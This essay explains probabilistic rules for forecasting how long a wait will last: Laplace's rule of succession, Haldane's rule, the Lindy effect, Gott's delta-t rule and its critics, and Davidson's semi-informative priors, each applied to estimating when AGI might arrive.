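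Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, ask why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance give different answers. They propose a method that needs no prior and usually gives an answer between the two, and they call the numerical differences small. The differences are small for the chance that an unbroken run continues, which is the question they study, where the two priors might give 98.6% and 99.3%. But for a forecaster waiting for the run to end, the corresponding chances are 1.4% and 0.7%, so one prior gives twice the probability of the other.

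### The sunrise and its critics

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sun. Taking history to be 5,000 years old, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 on another one tomorrow. Zabell (1989), whose *The Rule of Succession* traces the argument over two centuries, thinks Laplace received more ridicule for this than for anything else he wrote. The calculation was for someone who knew only the count, and critics tended to leave out Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes day and night.

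This reply defends Laplace, but it should worry anyone who uses his rule for a forecast, because forecasters always know more than the count. Augustus De Morgan, a 19th-century defender of Laplace, treated the rule's probability that an unbroken run will continue as a minimum that other knowledge would raise. That works for sunrises, but for an invention, other knowledge can raise or lower the probability. A string of successful prototypes, for example, is a reason to expect the run of failures to end sooner than the rule implies.

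Other critics attacked the uniform prior, which gives an event one knows nothing about a 50% chance of happening on the first trial. John Maynard Keynes asked whether, for someone who knows no Arabic, every statement in Arabic therefore has an even chance of being true. Defenders answered that the rule applies only where the forecaster has no prior knowledge. Zabell rejects this defence because understanding the words that describe an event already involves knowing something about it. He argues that they should instead admit that two possibilities are equally likely only if somebody judges them so. A forecaster who uses Laplace's rule for AGI has judged that success in 1957 was as likely as not, and can be asked to defend that judgment.

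The constant chance p comes from the picture of drawing balls from an urn, and the logician George Boole questioned whether watching nature is anything like that. The philosopher W. E. Johnson in the 1920s, and then the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, replaced the urn with a condition that a forecaster can check, now called exchangeability. Trials are exchangeable if the order of successes and failures makes no difference to the probability of the whole sequence. Draws from an urn are exchangeable, but years of AI research are not, because hardly anyone would think a single success as likely in 1957, with a handful of researchers and very weak computers, as in 2026. I think this is a strong objection to using calendar years as trials, but some other unit might make the trials more alike.

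### Haldane's rule, for events that may never happen

As m grows, the chance of m more failures, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), shrinks to zero, so Laplace's rule assumes that the event will happen eventually. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) likewise notes that, under a uniform prior, no number of confirming cases raises the probability of a law without exceptions above zero. Zabell calculates that Laplace's formula gives the sun only a 56% chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years.

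De Morgan accepted this because he held that finite experience can never justify a claim about all time. Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys replied in 1919 that the conclusion came from the prior. A uniform prior gives zero probability to p being exactly 0, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. A forecaster who thinks the event might be impossible therefore needs a prior that gives p = 0 a positive probability.

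The biologist J. B. S. Haldane turned this into a formula in 1932. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, reconstruct it. Put 50% on "never" and spread the other 50% uniformly over p, as Laplace did. The hypothesis "never" gives n failures a probability of 1, while Laplace's gives them 1/(n + 1), so n failures multiply the odds on "never" by n + 1. The probability of "never" rises to (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance of success on the next trial falls to 1/(n + 2)², the square of Laplace's figure. (Haldane's printed formula contains a slip that doubles this.)

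Haldane's rule suits some problems very well. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18. If the search were extended to twice that number, Laplace's rule would give an even chance of finding a counterexample. Haldane's rule would give a chance of practically zero, which is closer to what mathematicians think.

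After 70 failures, Haldane's rule gives a 98.6% probability that AGI never arrives and a 0.17% probability that it arrives by 2036, compared with 12% by 2036 under Laplace's rule. Most of that gap comes from the fault already described. Laplace's half of the mixture gives AGI a high chance of arriving almost at once, so 70 failures count heavily against that half and raise the probability of "never". Wagenmakers and colleagues also give a version in which the event is possible but hard, so long runs of failure are unsurprising. If the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success, the same 70 failures multiply the odds on "never" by only 1.23.

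| Belief in "never" at the start | After 70 failures, if the rival gives the first trial 1/2 | After 70 failures, if the rival gives the first trial 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.6% | 55% |
| 10% | 89% | 12% |

After 70 years without AGI, a forecaster who began with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible could be nearly sure that it is, or could have barely changed their mind, depending only on how soon they had expected AGI if it was possible.

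## Estimate the remaining wait from the elapsed wait: the Lindy effect

Both Laplace's rule and Sevilla and Erdil's formula give about an even chance that a long wait will continue for at least as long as it already has. Many people use the same estimate without knowing either, and call it the Lindy effect. The longer the wait so far, the longer the expected remaining wait. Most writing about the effect concerns how long things such as books and buildings last, but here it applies to the wait for an event's first occurrence.

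### From comedians to books

The name comes from Lindy's, a New York restaurant where people in show business discussed who was succeeding and who was finished. Goldman (1964), in *Lindy's Law*, a magazine article about television, reported their theory that the more exposure a comedian had, the sooner his career would end, which is almost the opposite of the modern idea. They thought a comedian with a weekly programme would probably not survive his first season, while one who kept to guest appearances could last much longer.

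The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in 1982 for a different claim, that however much work a person has produced, on average they will produce the same amount again. Ord says it is unclear whether Mandelbrot and the regulars at Lindy's were describing the same principle.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, extended the idea in his 2012 book *Antifragile* to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan. He expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more years, he then expects another fifty. He says the effect does not apply to "perishable" things such as people, who have fewer years left as they age. Ord answers that many insects, frogs and grasses are perishable but still show the effect over much of their lives, because so many die young that the survivors have longer left than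 a newborn.

### The mean or the median

In the broad version of the Lindy effect, the remaining wait grows, by however little, as the elapsed wait grows. This happens whenever the hazard falls steadily. Mandelbrot's narrower version sets the mean remaining wait equal to the elapsed wait, while other writers set the median equal to it.

Each narrow version requires a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of lasting beyond t falls as a power of t. If the wait has already lasted t₀ years, then

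P(still waiting at t) = (t₀/t)^α

The exponent α controls how quickly the chance falls, so a larger α means a shorter wait. In Taleb (2011), *Notes to the Chapter on Prophecy*, an online appendix to his book, the expected total wait is α/(α − 1) times the wait so far, so the mean remaining wait is t₀/(α − 1), which equals t₀ when α is 2. Eliazar (2017) calls this lengthening of expected lifetimes "anti-aging" in *Lindy's Law*. According to Ord, Eliazar showed that the distribution must be Pareto if the mean remaining wait is always the same multiple of the elapsed wait.

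The median remaining wait is the value of t at which the formula equals one half, which is (2^(1/α) − 1) × t₀. When α is 1, the median is t₀, and the chance of still waiting is 1/3 at three times the present age and 1/4 at four times.

No single exponent makes both the mean and the median remaining wait equal to the elapsed wait. With α = 2 the median is only 41% of the elapsed wait. With α = 1 the mean is infinite, because extremely long waits are common enough to push the average above any number. A forecaster who says "expect to wait as long again" therefore has to say whether this is a mean or a median.

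### How the average hazard falls when no hazard does

The Lindy effect does not require the event to really become less likely each year, even though a Pareto wait has a falling hazard. Ord shows this with a case in which the hazard is constant but unknown. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of an event never changes and is equally likely to be 20%, 5% or 1%.

The chance in the first year is the average of the three, 8.7%. Suppose ten years then pass without the event. The probability of this is 11% if the yearly chance is 20%, 60% if it is 5%, and 90% if it is 1%. Updating on this therefore moves most of the forecaster's belief to the lower rates.

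| Years without the event | Belief in 20% a year | Belief in 5% a year | Belief in 1% a year | Chance in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 7% | 37% | 56% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 22% | 77% | 1.9% |
| 70 | almost 0 | 5% | 95% | 1.2% |

The chance in the last column falls by a factor of seven although each hypothesis has a constant hazard. It falls because the forecaster learns that the event was probably hard to bring about all along. Taleb describes old books as "aging in reverse", as if survival had made them sturdier. Ord grants that this can happen, but the Lindy effect is not evidence that it has, because an observer who was only learning how sturdy the books already were would see the same pattern.

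Ord then replaces the three hypotheses with every constant hazard between 0 and some maximum K, all equally likely at the start. Averaging their survival curves gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt), a power law with exponent 1. The median remaining wait therefore approaches the elapsed wait, and the average hazard approaches 1/t. After 70 years, the average hazard is about 1/70, or 1.4% a year, for any K that makes Kt large.

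This works only when Kt is large. A forecaster who was sure from the start that the hazard was below 1% a year has K = 0.01, so after 70 years Kt is only 0.7. Their median remaining wait has grown from 159 years to 187, so the broad version holds. But it is much longer than 70 years, because 70 years without the event is unsurprising to someone who always expected a long wait.

A theorem in *The Median Residual Lifetime* covers cases like this one more neatly. It identifies the only distribution whose median remaining wait rises linearly with the elapsed wait, a relative of the Pareto that results from averaging constant hazards under a particular family of priors. The line need not start at zero. With an exponent of 1, a forecaster whose initial median was 30 years has a median of 100 more years after 70 years without the event. The plain Pareto formula would have predicted almost no wait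 on a project's first day, and the same fault makes Laplace's rule too optimistic about young projects.

### When the true hazard is rising

Research budgets usually grow and tools usually improve, so a forecaster may doubt that the hazard is constant. Ord repeats the calculation for a hazard that grows in proportion to time raised to a power b, when the forecaster knows b but not the scale. The result is again a power law, with exponent b + 1.

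If the hazard grows in proportion to time (b = 1), the exponent is 2 and the average hazard approaches 2/t. This average falls over time even though the hazard rises under every hypothesis the forecaster is considering. Each year without the event is evidence that the scale is lower than expected, and this outweighs the growth. The Lindy effect is still weaker than with a constant hazard. After 70 years, the median remaining wait is 29 years instead of 70, and with b = 2 it is 18.

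The Lindy effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. The average hazard then settles at a constant, and the median remaining wait settles at the time the hazard takes to double. If the hazard doubles every ten years, a forecaster would expect to wait about ten more years whether there have been 70 failures or 100. Human mortality grows this way in later life, which Ord suggests may be why people do not show the Lindy effect. Whether an invention shows the effect depends on how fast the effort behind it grows and how much that effort improves the odds.

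The effect also disappears in the long run if the forecaster is certain that the hazard is above some positive minimum. The table above includes no rate below 1% a year, so the yearly chance cannot fall below 1% and the mean remaining wait can never exceed 100 years. The yearly chance after 70 years, 1.2%, is already close to that minimum. For the Lindy effect to continue, the forecaster has to give some probability to rates arbitrarily close to zero. A claim such as "with this much money behind it, the chance must be at least 2% a year" therefore limits the mean remaining wait to 50 years, however long the wait has already been, and the forecaster should have to defend it.

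### Taleb's random walk

In *Lindy as a Distance from an Absorbing Barrier*, Taleb (2024) proposes a different mechanism, which Ord explains. Every entity starts with the same level of health, which then moves up and down at random, with no tendency in either direction. The entity dies when its health reaches a minimum. Survival times follow a power law with exponent 1/2, so the chance of survival halves each time the age quadruples, and the median remaining life is three times the life so far.

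Here the entity does change, but it is as likely to get weaker as stronger. A long life is evidence that its health is well above the minimum needed to survive, so an observer expects it to go on.

For an invention, the level would be the distance still to go, which new obstacles increase and discoveries reduce. Most research is supposed to shorten this distance on average, and if it does so at a steady pace, the tail of the distribution becomes exponential and the Lindy effect fades. A forecaster who uses the exponent 1/2 is therefore assuming that research so far has made no net progress, which may be true of some problems.

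### Populations and single forecasts

The Lindy effect can hold for a population or for one person's beliefs. Ord calls these the empirical and epistemic Lindy effects, and the mathematics is the same for both.

Testing for the empirical effect requires data on lifetimes. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, studied the times between air conditioning failures in a fleet of jet aircraft. When the data from all the aircraft were pooled, the failure rate seemed to fall as time passed since the last repair, but the intervals for each aircraft separately fitted a constant rate. Some aircraft failed more often than others, so the longest intervals came mainly from the reliable ones. Similarly, an atom of an unknown isotope shows the Lindy effect, although atoms of any one isotope do not. Ord uses this to argue against Taleb's claim that the effect holds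 at every level of detail, for each type of car as well as for cars in general.

Even human lifespans can briefly show the Lindy effect. *Some (mis)Understanding of life Expectancy, with some good news* gives an example in which half of all babies die at birth and the rest live 80 years. Life expectancy is 40 at birth and 80 a moment later for the survivors.

An event with no precedent, such as AGI, has no population of completed waits, so only the epistemic effect can apply. Ord points out that experiments cannot really refute this effect, and that the useful question is which priors, models and evidence produce it. Even good statistics on how long books stay in print or strikes last do not show that the wait for AGI is Lindy. The forecaster can only justify the estimate by being uncertain about the hazard in the right way. Someone with a good life table is not uncertain in that way, because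 the table combines millions of deaths, and learning that one more person has reached 60 barely changes the estimated hazards.

### Choosing an exponent after 70 years

If 2026 ends without AGI, the wait since 1956 will have lasted 70 years. The table gives the forecast under each exponent.

| Exponent | Assumption that produces it | Median further wait | Mean further wait | Chance in the next ten years |
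|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Distance to the goal wanders at random | 210 years | infinite | 6% |
| 1 | Constant hazard of unknown size | 70 years | infinite | 12.5% |
| 2 | Hazard of unknown size, growing in proportion to time | 29 years | 70 years | 23% |
| 3 | Hazard of unknown size, growing with the square of time | 18 years | 35 years | 33% |

The same record of failure supports a chance of anywhere from 6% to 33% for the next decade, depending on the exponent. Taleb calls an exponent of 2 "reasonable" without saying why. In Sevilla and Erdil's formula, the exponent is the number of events counted, real or virtual. Since the record contains no successes, using an exponent of 2 means adding two virtual ones, compared with one for an exponent of 1. A forecaster who knows only that 70 years have passed has little reason to use an exponent above 1. To justify a higher one, the forecaster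 would need to argue that the hazard has been growing since 1956 and estimate roughly how fast.

With an exponent of 1, each year of waiting adds a year to the median remaining wait and so moves the median date two years later. The forecaster who gave a median of 2096 at the end of 2026 would give 2116 at the end of 2036.

The spread around the median is also very wide. With an exponent of 1 and 70 years elapsed, there is a 25% chance that the event comes within 23 years and a 25% chance that it takes more than 210. A forum post, *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, tests the rule on the wheeled beach huts that swimmers changed in, which were in use from about 1735 to the early 1920s. For each year of that period, the post doubled the huts' age to estimate their total lifespan, and counted the estimate as correct if it was within 25% of the true one. The rule was right for only about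 a quarter of the period, and the post concludes that it is usually wrong.

That criticism is fair to anyone who treats the doubled age as a precise prediction, but it isn't specific to bathing machines. Doubling the age of anything comes within 25% of its true lifespan when the age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of that lifespan, which is a quarter of its life. The Pareto distribution with exponent 1 also gives a 25% chance of being that close, so the rule failed exactly as often as its own distribution implies. The post's preferred multiple, 1.25 times the age, comes that close 40% of the time. However, under the same distribution the true lifespan exceeds 1.25 times the age 80% of the time, so a forecaster who used that multiple to predict an arrival time would usually name a date that was too early.

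## Judge whether Gott's delta-t rule can be used

A wait that follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, reached the same forecast from an argument about the observer, without mentioning hazards or trials. His paper *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) became famous for its forecast that the human species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The rule is tempting because it needs only a start date.

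### The argument from a random moment

Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday in 1969, as he recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997). The Wall was eight years old, and he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. He hadn't come to see it go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its life, with a 50% chance of being in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life would have passed, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

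In his *Nature* paper, Gott used the 95% confidence level that scientists usually ask for. The middle 95% of a lifetime runs from 1/40 of the way through to 39/40, so with 95% confidence the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. The general form of this rule, called Gott's delta-t rule, gives a chance of 1/(1 + Y) that the future is at least Y times as long as the past. Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as trials get shorter.

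To apply the rule to an event that has not happened, the forecaster treats the wait for it as something with a beginning and an end. If 2026 ends without AGI, the wait that began in 1956 will have lasted 70 years.

| Confidence | Future as a multiple of the past | Berlin Wall, seen in 1969 | Wait for AGI, seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1/3 to 3 | 2⅔ to 24 years | 23 to 210 years |
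| 80% | 1/9 to 9 | 11 months to 72 years | 8 to 630 years |
| 95% | 1/39 to 39 | 2.5 months to 312 years | 1.8 to 2,730 years |

Gott's 95% range for AGI runs from October 2028 to the year 4756. The upper end hardly matters for planning, but the lower end implies only a 2.5% chance that AGI arrives before October 2028, which is a strong claim. Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that it would arrive by January 2029.

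A wait can also end without the event. Gott counts something as over when it ceases to exist or when nobody is left to observe it, so the wait for AGI would end if people gave up trying to build it. The rule's 12.5% chance that the wait ends in the next ten years includes both the arrival of AGI and people giving up.

### Tests on plays, leaders and baseball

Gott began testing the rule on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published it. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) describes how he used the *New Yorker* to list all 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then open, phoned each theatre to ask how long its show had been running, and later noted when it closed. *Marisol* was 7 days old and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* was 3,885 days old and ran for 2,663 more. By 2007, 40 shows had closed, all within the 95% limits, and Ord reports 42 out of 42 by 2016. About two misses would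 be expected among 42 shows, but if the shows were independent, the chance of no misses was about 12%, so the result is not very surprising.

The larger test covered all 313 heads of state and heads of government in power on the same day. Assuming nobody stays in office past 100, the rule had been right about 295 of them by July 2003 and wrong about 17, with one still undecided, a success rate of 94.55% of the decided cases.

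The physicist Carlton Caves (2000) objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that ranges this wide are bound to succeed. His objection is fair for *Nature* itself, since the rule's range was between 3 and 4,800 more years of publication. But the 17 leaders the rule missed are evidence against it, because a range too wide for its stated confidence would have missed fewer.

Two of Gott's forecasts were about when an event would happen, which is closer to what a forecaster of inventions needs. In October 1999, 723 days after the record one-day fall in the Dow Jones share index, he forecast with 95% confidence that a larger fall would come between November 1999 and the end of 2076, unless people stopped recording the index. A larger fall came in April 2000. In 1996 he had forecast that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it again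 between 1999 and 5077, and they won in 2005.

Both forecasts were correct, though another method would have done better on the baseball forecast. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that Gott's rule gave the White Sox a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Giving all 30 clubs an equal chance each year would have made it 26%. One win can't settle which method is better, but the equal-chance method uses the number of clubs, which anyone could look up.

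### Buch's objection: the rule needs a prior

Caves describes a letter to *Nature* in which P. Buch objected to a step in Gott's argument. Gott begins with the probability of each age given the total duration, and ends with the probability of each duration given the age. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' rule, which requires a prior over durations, and Gott had not stated one.

Gott replied with a prior that weights each possible total duration T in proportion to 1/T. This is Sevilla and Erdil's scale-invariant prior applied to durations instead of rates, and it gives every tenfold range the same weight. If someone is equally likely to look at a thing at any point in its T years, the chance of looking at one particular moment is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives 1/T². After the forecaster removes durations shorter than the present age and rescales, the chance that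 the total exceeds T is the present age divided by T, which is Gott's rule.

Gott found the same calculation in a puzzle by Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has. Assuming the trams are numbered upward from 1, Jeffreys put the chance of at least 200 trams at 50% and the chance of at least 1,000 at 10%.

Buch also complained that the weights add up to infinity, but Caves agrees with Gott that this does no harm here.

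Gott justified this prior by arguing that all observers could use it and that its results match his principle. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, call this reasoning circular. They prefer an argument by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that this prior is the only one whose predictions do not depend on the date or the unit of time.

Gott met the objection, but his rule now depends on an assumption. A forecaster who uses the rule for AGI has to accept that, before the work began, a wait of 1,000 to 10,000 years was as likely as a wait of 10 to 100.

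### Caves's objection: the 95% holds only while the age is unknown

Caves accepts that a random visitor has a 95% chance of arriving in the middle 95% of something's life. He denies that the chance is still 95% after the visitor learns the thing's age.

Suppose, for example, that mathematicians pose new problems at a steady rate, and that half of the problems take exactly 10 years to solve and the other half exactly 90. A visitor who picks an open problem at random, without knowing its age, can correctly say that it has a 50% chance of staying open for at least as long as it has already been open. Learning the problem's age can change that probability.

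| Age of the problem | Years left | Actual chance that it lasts as long again | Chance under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7 or 87 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 years | 2 or 82, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 70 | 100% | 50% |
| 60 years | 30 | 0% | 50% |

Averaged over all the open problems, the chance that a forecast from Gott's rule comes true is exactly 50%, but at most ages it is 0% or 100%. Someone forecasting AGI always knows how long the wait has lasted so far, so the average doesn't help them.

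Caves also finds a mistake in the calculation that Buch suggested and Gott adopted. It leaves out the fact that a random visitor is nine times as likely to come across a 90-year problem as a 10-year problem, because the 90-year problem is open on nine times as many dates. Correcting this multiplies the weight of each duration T by T, which cancels the factor of 1/T for looking at one particular moment. Only the ordinary update for years without the event remains, and the randomness of the visit adds nothing to it. This update gives Gott's rule only if the prior is proportional to 1/T², which means that the survival function falls as 1/t.

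To make the point, Caves offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 he had a notary certify a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were more than ten years old, and Gott's rule gave each of them a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott would have gained $3,000 on average, with an 11% chance of losing money overall. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets". When Caves contacted the owners in 2008, all six dogs had died.

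Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest are special by definition. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. That is probably true, but he concedes most of Caves's argument. Gott had applied the rule to himself at age 46.3, forecasting that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years, and a rule that works only on a mixture of ages can't justify a forecast about one man of known age.

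Gott has a better reply to the technical point. He agrees that the extra factor of T cancels the 1/T when the forecaster has data on durations. But if the time scale is unknown, he argues, the durations of things already found in progress should get weights of 1/T, and his rule follows. Caves recognised in 2008 that this is an equivalent way to state the assumption behind the rule. The two men agree on the formula and that it requires ignorance of the time scale, but disagree about how often forecasters are that ignorant. Caves thinks such ignorance is rare for human institutions, because careers and generations set a scale. His example was the Chicago Cubs, who had last won the World Series in 1908. In 2008, eight years before their next win, Gott's rule gave them a 50% chance of going another 99 years without a title, compared with 3.5% if all clubs had equal chances.

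### Sober's objection, and the two geysers

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, thinks that a forecaster without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland quote him as saying that "all claims about the relationship of prior duration to longevity must be judged empirically". On his view, Gott needs evidence before he can assume that the present is a random moment.

Monton and Kierland answer with a story about a visitor to a park full of geysers. The visitor knows nothing about how long geysers last, but a clock beside each one shows how long it has been erupting. In Gott's retelling, one has been going for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. It would be no surprise if the young geyser stopped while the visitor was watching, but it would be astonishing if the old one did. Someone who followed Sober would have to be equally unsurprised by both. Monton and Kierland grant that his position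 is consistent, and imagine him replying that most geysers might last slightly over 10 years, in which case the old one would be due to stop. They respond that there are many more possibilities in which the old geyser would not be about to stop.

The geysers support the broad claim that a longer past suggests a longer future, but not any particular number. Monton and Kierland defend only the broad claim, which they say holds "in many circumstances". They also reject Caves's early charge that Gott meant the rule to be universal, since Gott said that data on durations should take precedence. Caves replies by listing things to which Gott has applied the rule, including Christianity, General Motors and the Great Wall of China.

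Sober's advice is also more practical for inventions than for geysers in a park, because a forecaster can look up how long other inventions took.

### Weatherson's objection: two plays at once

Brian Weatherson's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) shows that the rule can contradict itself. Suppose play A has run for 20 weeks and play B for 10, so the state "both plays are running" has lasted 10 weeks. Gott's rule gives a 50% chance that B will run for at least another 10 weeks, and the same chance that both plays will. This implies that if B is still running in 10 weeks, A is certain to be running too, which is absurd.

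Goldbach's conjecture dates from 1742 and the wait for AGI from 1956, so by the end of 2026 people will have been waiting for both at once for 70 years. Gott's rule gives an 87.5% chance that AGI does not arrive in the next ten years, and the same chance that neither AGI nor a proof of Goldbach's conjecture arrives. Together these imply that if AGI does not arrive in that decade, a proof is certain not to arrive either, although the rule applied to Goldbach's conjecture alone gives a proof a 3.4% chance.

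Commenters on Weatherson's post replied that how long both plays keep running depends on the two individual runs and cannot have the same prior as each of them. One added that someone who knows A opened before B cannot be looking at a random moment in A's run. Weatherson answered that if merely knowing such things makes a moment special, the rule never applies. The commenters are right about the mathematics, since coherent priors for two plays fix the prior for the pair. A forecaster should therefore apply the rule to at most one event and derive the chances of any linked events from that forecast by ordinary probability.

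### Right half the time and still far off

Ord explains how Gott's rule can pass Gott's tests but fail on Caves's dogs. If someone guesses at every moment of an 80-year life that the time left equals the time already lived, the guess will be too low until age 40 and too high after that. It is too low exactly half the time, and the same is true for a lifetime of any length. It must therefore be true for any population of lifetimes, even one in which the old have less time left than the young.

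A guess that is too high as often as it is too low can still be far off. For the mathematical problems, "as long again" is off by 41 years on average. Someone who knew that problems take either 10 or 90 years could reduce the average error to 8 years. Ord shows that the median remaining wait, calculated from the true survival function, always has the smallest average error, and that it equals "as long again" only when the survival function falls as 1/t.

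Gott's figures fit this account. Using actuarial tables, he calculated that his 95% range would be right for 96% of people alive in 1993, but would be most accurate for the middle-aged and less accurate for the very young and the very old.

For a single awaited event, the rule's early and late guesses balance only over the whole wait. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040, 84 years after the wait began in 1956. A forecaster who guessed each year that the remaining wait would equal the elapsed wait would have named dates that were too early until 1998 and too late after that. At the end of 2026, the guess would be 2096. The balance is little help to someone who has to make a decision in 2026.

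### People ask when arrival looks near

Gott says he would not use his rule at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Awaited inventions have a similar problem, but near the end of the wait. A commenter on Centauri Dreams (2012), a site about interstellar travel, objected that the chance of someone asking how far along spaceflight has come depends on the answer. If people ask about an invention mostly when it is nearly ready, they are likely to be asking late in the wait, and Gott's rule will overestimate the time remaining.

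The size of the error depends on how strongly interest grows. If the chance of asking rises in proportion to the fraction of the wait that has passed, the chance of being in the first half of the wait is a quarter instead of a half, and the chance that the future is at least Y times the past becomes 1/(1 + Y)². This is the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, this time derived from when people ask. It cuts the median remaining wait for AGI from 70 years to 29.

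However, arrival can look near when it isn't. People also get excited, and ask when something will arrive, when a field is founded and after each false start. Weatherson mocked the rule using the iPhone, which was three weeks old when he wrote. By Gott's formula, it had an even chance of disappearing within another three weeks. He was writing about it so early because it had just been launched. The rule's forecast is too short when interest clusters at the start of something.

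Nobody has measured how interest in AGI is spread over the wait, and the end of the wait is unknown, so a forecaster can't calculate the right correction. It is better to ask what prompted the question. If it was a new model's test score, the forecaster should update on the score directly. Raising the exponent as well because people are asking would count the same score twice.

### When to use the rule

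What survives the objections is a rule for someone who knows almost nothing. It is reasonable to use it if three conditions hold:

1. The forecaster has no knowledge of how long such things usually last. Anyone who has that knowledge should start from it, then delete the past and rescale.
2. The start is definite. Counting the wait for AGI from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, would make it 14 years old at the end of 2026 and move the median date from 2096 to 2040.
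3. The event had no part in the choice of moment. A useful check is whether the forecaster would have asked the question this year if there had been no news.

| Case | Typical duration unknown? | Definite start? | Moment unrelated to the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Wall, seen by a tourist in 1969 | Roughly | Yes, 1961 | Yes |
| Geyser with a clock beside it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog aged over ten | No | Yes | Yes |
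| Marriage, judged at the wedding | No | Yes | No |
| Wait for AGI, judged at the end of 2026 | Only if the forecaster ignores comparable projects | By convention, 1956 | Rarely |

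## Set the starting odds from comparable projects: semi-informative priors

Gott's rule suits a forecaster who has no idea how long such things usually take. Someone waiting for an invention has some idea from the record of other ambitious research projects, since most of the successful ones took decades. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson worked out how to put that record into Laplace's rule. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received a yearly message on how much effort went into AI and whether AGI had arrived. A semi-informative prior is what that person could reasonably believe about when AGI will arrive.

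### Four inputs and an update formula

Forecasters who apply Laplace's rule to AGI choose values for four inputs, often without noticing. Davidson states these inputs explicitly so that forecasters can change them.

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule uses one.
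- The regime start-time for AGI is usually 1956.
- The trial definition in his basic version is a calendar year of sustained research, so a year in which nobody works on the problem does not count.

Write the first-trial probability as 1/N and the number of virtual successes as v. If v of the imagined trials are successes, and successes make up 1/N of them, the forecaster has imagined vN trials. Adding n real failures brings the total to vN + n, while the number of successes stays at v. The chance of success on the next trial is therefore

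v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

N records how hard the task looked before anyone started, and n/v records what the failures have added. Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives back Laplace's 1/(n + 2). With one virtual success, the forecaster starts with an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials, and after n failures the chance that the next m trials also fail is

(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

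In his central case for calendar years, Davidson uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and a 1956 start. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures, through the end of 2036, was 363/379, which left a 4.2% chance of AGI by then.

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures. The chance for 2027 will be 1/370, and the chance for the ten years through 2036 will be 10/379, or 2.6%. Laplace's rule gives 12% for the same ten years. Almost all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from the shorter window. The chance for a new 16-year window starting in 2027 would still be 4.2%, because six more failures hardly change an estimate that was already 1/364.

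A reader checking someone else's forecast should make sure it doesn't confuse inputs with outputs. Epoch AI's guide gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is his resulting probability of AGI by 2036. Using 4% as the input would have implied an even chance of AGI by 1980, and the resulting forecast for 2036 would have been 15%.

### Reference classes and the 1/300

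Davidson derives a value or a limit for the first-trial probability from each of several reference classes, and gives more weight to the classes that seem more relevant to AGI. With one virtual success, if a share q of comparable projects succeeds within m years, the first-trial probability is 1/N, where N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q. In an example with made-up data, he supposes that people solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which gives 1/61.

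Starting from a chance over decades also fixes a problem with Laplace's rule, whose early forecasts depend on the unit of time. A forecaster who counts in months would start with a chance of 1/3,589 for the first month, and one who counts in years would start with 1/300 for the first year, but both would give the same chance of the event happening by any later date.

Davidson considers the most relevant class to be technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build and that experts think feasible. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Without adjustment, that median gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 6.5% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027. His cautious estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300, about a quarter of 1/76, partly because the list includes only projects that succeeded and so doesn't show how many similar ones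 failed.

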